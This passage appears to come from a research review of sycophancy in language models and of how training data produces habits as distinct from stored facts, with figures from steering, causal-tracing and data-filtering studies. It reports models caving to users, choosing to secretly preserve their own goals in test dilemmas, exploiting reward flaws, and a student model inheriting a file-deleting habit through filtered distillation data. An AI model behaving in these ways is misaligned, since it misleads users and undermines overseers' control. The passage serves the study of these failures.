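A model may still hold some facts less firmly than others. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B with opposite opinions on 25 topics in separate conversations. The model almost never agreed with clear falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. On seven topics, it agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. Most of these were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs, but one was a common misconception about sugar. This is only partial evidence that models give up weakly held facts more easily, because Buchan compared kinds of statement and did not measure the model's confidence in each fact. If they do, stored content also partly explains some dropped answers, and more training on those facts might make the model firmer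 about them.

The claim that the user adds no evidence is more debatable. A user's disagreement can be evidence, because people presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and a model is 80% sure of its answer. After an objection, the probability that it was right is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57

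The model should be less confident but keep its answer, since no alternative can be more likely. If it had been only 60% sure, the probability that its answer was correct would fall to 33%, and switching could be reasonable.

In tests by Genadi and colleagues, yielding to objections made answers worse overall. After an objection, Gemma-3-4B changed 41% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 23% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. However, the researchers objected to every answer, right or wrong, and the model had no information showing that the objections were uninformative.

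Buchan's experiment is harder to explain as a response to evidence. Agreement was 93% when the prompt cast the model as a friend in casual conversation, but 2% on the same topics when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment of what "a user claims". The user's opinion was the same in both prompts, so its value as evidence can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also cite Bayesian work by Atwell and others, which concluded that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy.

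Even a justified change of mind would be inference behaviour, because the model would be weighing the user's words against its stored content. Whether the user supplied evidence determines only whether the change is a failure. An instruction that contains no facts can reduce sycophancy. When Genadi and colleagues told models to stay truthful and not to agree blindly, the share of correct answers that Llama-3.2-3B dropped fell from 51.7% to 37.5%, but the instruction made no difference to Gemma-3-4B.

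### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for a difference between a model's activations when it accepts a false claim and when it accepts a true one. If sycophancy were simply too much agreement, the model would process both in the same way. The study used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations in examples with it and in examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as its direction.

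In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a similarity below 0.2 in every layer. The model therefore seems to represent agreement first and distinguish true claims from false ones later.

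Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction to see whether they could change one behaviour without changing the others. In each table cell, the first figure is the change in the intended behaviour and the second is the largest change in either of the others. Both are in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
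| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation is clearest in these artificial examples, where the researchers added the praise. On a harder set of common misconceptions, steering towards sycophantic agreement still affected that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others. A developer who reduces flattery therefore can't assume that the model will also stop agreeing with false claims.

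### Tracing the user's opinion through the network

The attention part of each layer is divided into heads that move different information. Genadi and colleagues trained probes on individual heads and on other parts of two small models to predict whether the model would abandon a correct answer. A probe on the activations passed between layers reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma-3-4B, but steering those activations did not reduce sycophancy. Steering a few heads in the middle layers reduced the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

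Random pushes to the heads lowered Llama's rate to 42.7%, so part of its improvement may be unrelated to sycophancy. The heads that best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's doubt. Genadi and colleagues also steered along a direction that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. This made answers more accurate but barely changed how often the model gave in to the user, which suggests that accuracy and resistance to pushback depend on partly separate mechanisms.

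Chen and colleagues used causal tracing to track the effect of a user's opinion through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared three prompts. The model answered the first correctly. In the second, the user stated a wrong answer and the model adopted it. The third contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so the letter of the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. They copied activations from the first run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the original answer.

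Copying had almost no effect with the swapped letters until layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer, but it had an effect with the user's opinion from about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the answer position several layers before retrieval began, carried by a small group of early heads. Replacing the output of four heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers selected only questions that the model had answered sycophantically. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the opinion.

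These early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved a head's output into an unrelated question, it barely raised the probability of the original wrong answer. The heads also responded to descriptions of the answer, as eight of the ten most influential heads were the same whether the user gave hydrogen's letter or described it as the lightest and most abundant element.

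A bare "Are you sure?" works differently because it names no alternative. Only four of the ten heads were the same, and several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, which Chen and colleagues infer these heads suppress. The correct answer is then still present in the activations as the model abandons it, which is strong evidence that the model has not lost the fact.

### How steering works

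Steering has four steps. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, apply the standard method, contrastive activation addition, to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B:

1. They collect about 2,000 questions in which the user states an opinion, each with one answer that agrees and one that doesn't.
2. They run the model on both answers and record its activations at one layer near the middle of the network.
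3. They average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, v, that points towards sycophancy.
4. While the model answers new questions, they add a multiple of v to its activations.

If h is the original activation and α the strength coefficient, the new activation is

h' = h + αv

Suppose activations have only two components, and the averages are (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 2) for the others. Then v is (2, −1). If α is −0.5, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (2, 1.5), halfway between the two averages. The size of real activations varies between models, so the same α can be weak in one model and destructive in another. Kelkar and colleagues therefore choose α using a separate set of questions.

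On philosophical questions, Gemma chose the user's side 59.7% of the time without steering, and Qwen 84%. Steering lowered Gemma's rate by 8.9 percentage points. A vector for the role of a sceptic, which other researchers had extracted without any examples of sycophancy, lowered it by 9.6 points. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy, so some of the effect probably came from disturbing the model.

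Yang and colleagues found that steering a model towards sycophancy can be easier than steering it away. Steering SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, towards sycophancy raised its average sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, while steering it equally strongly in the other direction lowered the score only to 16.8.

Too much strength ruins the output. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen too hard along one role vector, it began repeating "the truth that is the truth". Weaker steering can do less obvious damage by making the model reject true statements. Buchan's steering vector, taken from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing answers, reduced Llama-3-8B's agreement with true statements by 20%, including the statement that the Earth is round. The effects at three strengths were:

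- At a strength of 1, the model agreed with 33% of the opinions on which it had sided with both camps, and with 78% of true statements.
- At a strength of 2, the figures were 9% and 72%.
- At a strength of 4, fewer than 68% of its replies were valid answers.

The damage was worse when the prompt did not encourage agreement. With a neutral prompt and a strength of 1, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. A developer who tested only false claims would see the benefit but not this drop.

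Buchan's results seem to conflict with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who reduced genuine agreement and increased sycophantic agreement almost independently. But Buchan's vector contrasts agreement of any kind with disagreement, while theirs isolates one kind of agreement. Buchan also steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds hardest to separate in early layers, though in a different model.

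Kelkar and colleagues report that neither the sycophancy vector nor the roles of sceptic and judge made Qwen less factually accurate. In a small test of 16 true and false claims, Qwen gave the correct fact every time under each of these conditions. But they checked only whether the fact appeared in the reply, so a reply that first disagreed with a true claim and then restated it could pass.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

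Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training. This explanation goes back to a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that people and the models trained to predict their preferences often favour well-written sycophantic answers. Training on such judgments would directly reward agreement.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o seemed to confirm this. In April 2025 the company released an update, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering and eager to validate users. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests before release had not specifically measured sycophancy.

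Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks to test the explanation on three open model families whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as rebuttals become more forceful. The Perez test measures agreement with users' opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects a user's self-image. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

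| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
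| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produced the largest late increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on the Perez test.

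Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a very different result with one of the same models. They tested Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, and followed each answer with a short challenge such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model dropped 12% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. By this measure, only about three eighths of the later sycophancy was present before preference training.

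The difficulty of the tests may explain much of the difference between the studies' results. SycEval escalates to rebuttals with justifications and citations, and Olmo 3 gave way to those about 60% of the time before preference training began. A milder challenge would start from a lower rate, which leaves more room for an increase. The studies agree more on the direction of the change. Three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found were in Olmo 3. In both studies, preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to drop correct answers.

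Blank and colleagues trace the difference to the models that wrote the preference data. In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model dropped correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped produced 0.6%. Tülu 3's rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced its preference data with answers from the same two Qwen models.

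Hardly any of the pairs show a model giving in to a user. The student model seems to pick up a general difference between the two writers, which makes sycophancy one of several habits that developers can't find by reading individual examples. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not fix the problem.

The evidence therefore shows that the usual explanation is too simple, but it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, other models supplied the preference judgments, so neither study tests what happens when a company rewards the approval of its users, as OpenAI did. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from models that had already had preference training. Some of the sycophancy in that data may therefore have come from human preferences.

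Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten most influential heads that carry a user's opinion in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B were also among the top ten in the pretrained version. The ten strongest in the chat version had more than twice the effect they had before later training, while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. Later training therefore strengthened the model's response to opinions but barely affected its access to facts.

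Developers can also limit sycophancy during preference training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add a penalty when the model's preference for one answer over another depends on its sycophancy direction. Trained with this penalty on the same preference data, Olmo 3 7B stayed about as sycophantic as it had been after supervised fine-tuning and kept the improvements in its other abilities. The method also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion weights. Unlike steering, it does not require adjusting the activations every time the model answers.

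### Stored memories and the limits of supplying facts

An assistant's stored memories of a user can also cause sycophancy, because an old opinion can influence an answer even if the user doesn't repeat it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models of up to 8 billion weights. Some of the questions supplied objective evidence that contradicted a stored memory. Depending on which model graded the replies, three of the four models gave sycophantic answers to 96–100% of these questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 63–96%.

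Dropping every memory reduced sycophancy the most, but it also removed information the assistant needed for legitimate personal requests. Llama's average accuracy across all tasks was 13.5% without memories and 44.0% when another model decided which memories to keep, drop or label as the user's belief. This selective filter reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models, but it helped much less when a memory contradicted the supplied evidence. Adding mild steering lowered Llama's overall sycophancy rate from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

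These results explain why retrieval is not a reliable fix. When the retrieved page contradicts the user, a sycophantic model may still agree with the user.

Changing the stored facts doesn't fix the cause of sycophancy either. The false claim comes from the prompt, so developers can't delete it from the weights, and deleting the correct fact would only remove the answer the model should have kept. Strengthening one fact through editing or further training might help the model keep its answer when a user disputes that fact, but the model could still give in when the user disputes a different one.

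## Habits that come from training data

The most serious objection to separating stored content from inference behaviour is that models learn both from data. A model learns the habit of agreeing with users from its training text, much as it learns the date of a battle, and stores both in the same weights. Changing the data should therefore change either one, and the two kinds of failure may differ only in degree.

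### Precise knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues kept hazardous biology knowledge out of their models by filtering the training data, but two other groups had found that filtering toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less safe. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues conjectured that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity, trying to comply with harmful requests, and following a particular set of principles. For example, a model can name a particular virus mutation only if its training data mentioned it, but it can produce insults using words found in novels and news reports.

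### Training without toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion weights on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules and a lot of abuse. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25%. They then applied several methods meant to make the models less toxic. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

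| Treatment | No toxic text in training | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the clean model, trained without toxic text, was less toxic, as expected. After each treatment, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic than the clean one, though only slightly after prompting or fine-tuning. Steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, but weakly steering the model trained on toxic text did less damage than strongly steering the clean model and still resulted in less toxicity. When the forum's share of the training data rose above 10%, toxicity after steering increased again but stayed below the clean model's.

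Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features *j*

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have a dot product of 0.8. Pushing activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech. With a dot product of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

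The evidence from the language models themselves is less direct. Probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% toxic text, but probe accuracy does not measure how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with other directions.

Rathi and Radford trained a model without medical text, and it could still learn to refuse medical questions, probably because medical words were unfamiliar to it. By contrast, a model trained on clean text has seen most of the words in a toxic sentence, so it has to learn which combinations are toxic, and it learns this less well without toxic examples in its training data.

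In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied compliance with harmful requests. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of them. Each model then had ordinary chat training, which included refusals, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which tends to reduce refusals. The model pretrained on all the pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on pages that scored 0.

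Maini and colleagues reduced compliance by adding text. It fell to 33.6% when they included moderately harmful pages rewritten to give context and explain the dangers, to 25.1% when they also added refusals based on the worst pages, and to 20.0% with articles explaining why such requests are harmful. The five-point rise after filtering is weaker evidence than these falls, because keeping only the safest pages also discards a lot of useful information, which could make a model worse in other ways.

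O'Brien and colleagues tested their conjecture on two of these models. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and prompts containing examples of compliance worked on it much more often. The conjecture predicts this, but the same models had helped inspire it, so the result is not an independent test.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

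Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that deceive their makers and research papers about how real systems might do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose the same behaviour. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used word lists to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the documents in the main phase of training. For others, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a dilemma and behaves either well or badly.

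The test puts the model in the position of an AI assistant and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and wrote thousands of synthetic documents about the situation in each. They based another 1,503 questions on textbooks but wrote no documents about those situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any chat training.

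| Training data | Questions from articles (%) | Questions from textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about badly behaved AI | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Filtered, with documents about well-behaved AI | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Filtering reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. Removing text can therefore change a propensity, contrary to the simplest reading of the conjecture. Adding good examples reduced bad choices by 34 to 36 points, even without a filter. The result for the textbook questions matters more because the model could not have learned the answers from documents about the same situations.

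A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, since the researchers presented the options in both orders. The unfiltered model's 44.7% therefore indicates a weak preference for the good action, and the 50.8% after adding bad examples indicates almost no preference. The clearest evidence that documents can instil bad behaviour comes from a version trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. It chose the bad action for 73.5% of the article questions.

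The good examples did not improve the model's character in general, and its scores for the five main personality traits hardly changed. Adding fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about specific dilemmas. The model seems to have learned something fairly narrow about how an AI assistant acts when the stakes are high. This is close to a stored belief that the model acts on when the prompt casts it as an AI assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar result, in which documents stating that language models often exploit flaws in their training rewards made models do so more often.

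Part of the effect survived later training. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which most leading models now undergo. Some of the studies that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews found that such effects persist through reinforcement learning, while others found that they tend to disappear during training on reasoning.

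The results for models trained on bad examples were much like those of Li and colleagues. After chat training, and without the special prompt, the model trained on the examples throughout pretraining chose the bad action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on them only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining chose it 45% of the time. Early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to train away.

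### A habit from 250 examples

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has replied that the sum is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. The model has the right answer, so the failure is in its inference behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces similar habits to small groups of fine-tuning examples.

Researchers studied Tülu 3, whose developers have published all 940,000 or so of its fine-tuning examples. In about 250 of these, a user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject the premise of similar questions even when it was true. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

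Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. It rejected fewer true claims when they removed the examples, and also when they kept them but added correctly answered questions about real inventors. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The 250 examples were part of a larger dataset that teaches models to challenge users' assumptions, and removing that whole dataset reduced rejections of true claims further. The habit therefore came partly from the combination of examples.

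Researchers can look for the source of a habit by having a language model describe every training prompt and answer in short phrases. They then find the 1,000 training answers whose descriptions are most similar to that of a bad answer, and count which features their prompts share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes computer code in reply to formally worded questions that don't call for any. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 had formally worded prompts. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

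This search finds correlations, so confirming a cause requires a retraining experiment. The retraining did not include reinforcement learning, which can strengthen or weaken such habits. One habit that persisted after reinforcement learning was inventing results from a mathematics program that Tülu 3 can't run.

The invention habit is a counterexample to a broad reading of the conjecture, because it requires no precise knowledge but removing a few hundred examples reduced it. However, O'Brien and colleagues were writing about pretraining data, where a habit usually comes from far more text.

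### Habits that pass through filtered data

A developer can remove examples of a habit only by recognizing them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) created training examples that did not seem to show the habit. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They fine-tuned a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "erase" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest.

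Next they gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action. In one version of the test, the student wrote a plan in a single step. In the other, it used simulated tools over several turns and could investigate first. The table compares the student with the original model and two control students. One control's teacher had learned random harmless tasks. The other control's teacher had learned the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

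| Model | Destructive first choice, single step (%) | Destructive first choice, several turns (%) | Runs that destroyed something (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls show that part of the single-step effect does not come from the deleting teacher's habit of deleting. All three teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes chose a destructive one. When the models could investigate first, both control students made destructive first choices about as rarely as the original model. The deleting teacher's student still made them 20 percentage points more often than the closest control.

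Dang and colleagues also had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It found one such plan in 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the effect. They could not identify what carried the habit. The filter might have, since it removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and the selection of remaining tasks could contain a pattern that no single plan shows. But in larger models the filter kept most of the plans, and the habit was still passed on. The actions in the remaining plans were, if anything, more cautious than those of the control, so copying them should have made the student more careful.

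The size of the effect is very uncertain, since three runs of the single-step experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The students also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything, so they inherited a preference that applies in unclear cases. The result resembles how Olmo 3 became more sycophantic from training on preference data that hardly ever showed a model giving in to a user.

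Developers use distillation to pass on good habits deliberately. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filter harmful text and personal data from the pretraining data. They also train a separate teacher model for safety and distil its behaviour into the final model.

### What separates the cases

Filtering works better for some failures than for others, and the amount of text removed doesn't explain the difference. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and left the model at chance on one test of hazardous biology. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed about 9% and reduced bad choices by about a third on one set of questions and by almost half on the other.

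It matters more whether the remaining data can support the same answer. A model has little chance of working out a particular mutation from text on other subjects. But a model that has never read about AI can still draw on many stories of people who lie to protect themselves or tell the truth even when it harms them, and it has to do one or the other. Deleting the documents about a fact can leave the model without that fact, but when examples of a behaviour are deleted, the rest of the data determines how the model behaves instead. This may be why both Maini and Tice found that adding good examples did more than removing bad ones.

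The timing of the data also matters, according to a growing body of research noted in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). In experiments by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining cut bad choices on the article questions to 0.9%. Eleven times as many tokens, spread throughout pretraining, cut them only to 9.2%. After chat training the advantage disappeared, and the rates were 15.2% and 13.2%. Fine-tuning comes later still, and a few hundred examples were enough there. However, 250 examples make up about 0.03% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and would be a far smaller share of a pretraining set. To separate timing from quantity, researchers would have to put the same examples, in the same proportion, into both stages.

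As the objection says, data can cause both kinds of failure, and changing the data can sometimes fix either. The two kinds still differ in how far the effect of the data spreads. Training examples about Watt and the airplane changed what Tülu 3 said about Franklin and the lightning rod. Removing those examples gave the model no information about Franklin but made it less likely to reject true claims like the one about him, so by the counterfactual definition the failure was in inference behaviour. By contrast, a document that names a mutation mainly affects answers about that mutation.

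Failures vary in how widely they spread, and some fall between stored content and habit. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data include 220 examples about its own identity, which taught it that the Allen Institute for AI made it. It sometimes says that the institute made other companies' models too. The examples stored a true fact but also created a habit of giving that answer too widely. Telling the model who made Claude would correct one reply, but stopping the habit would probably take examples about many different developers.
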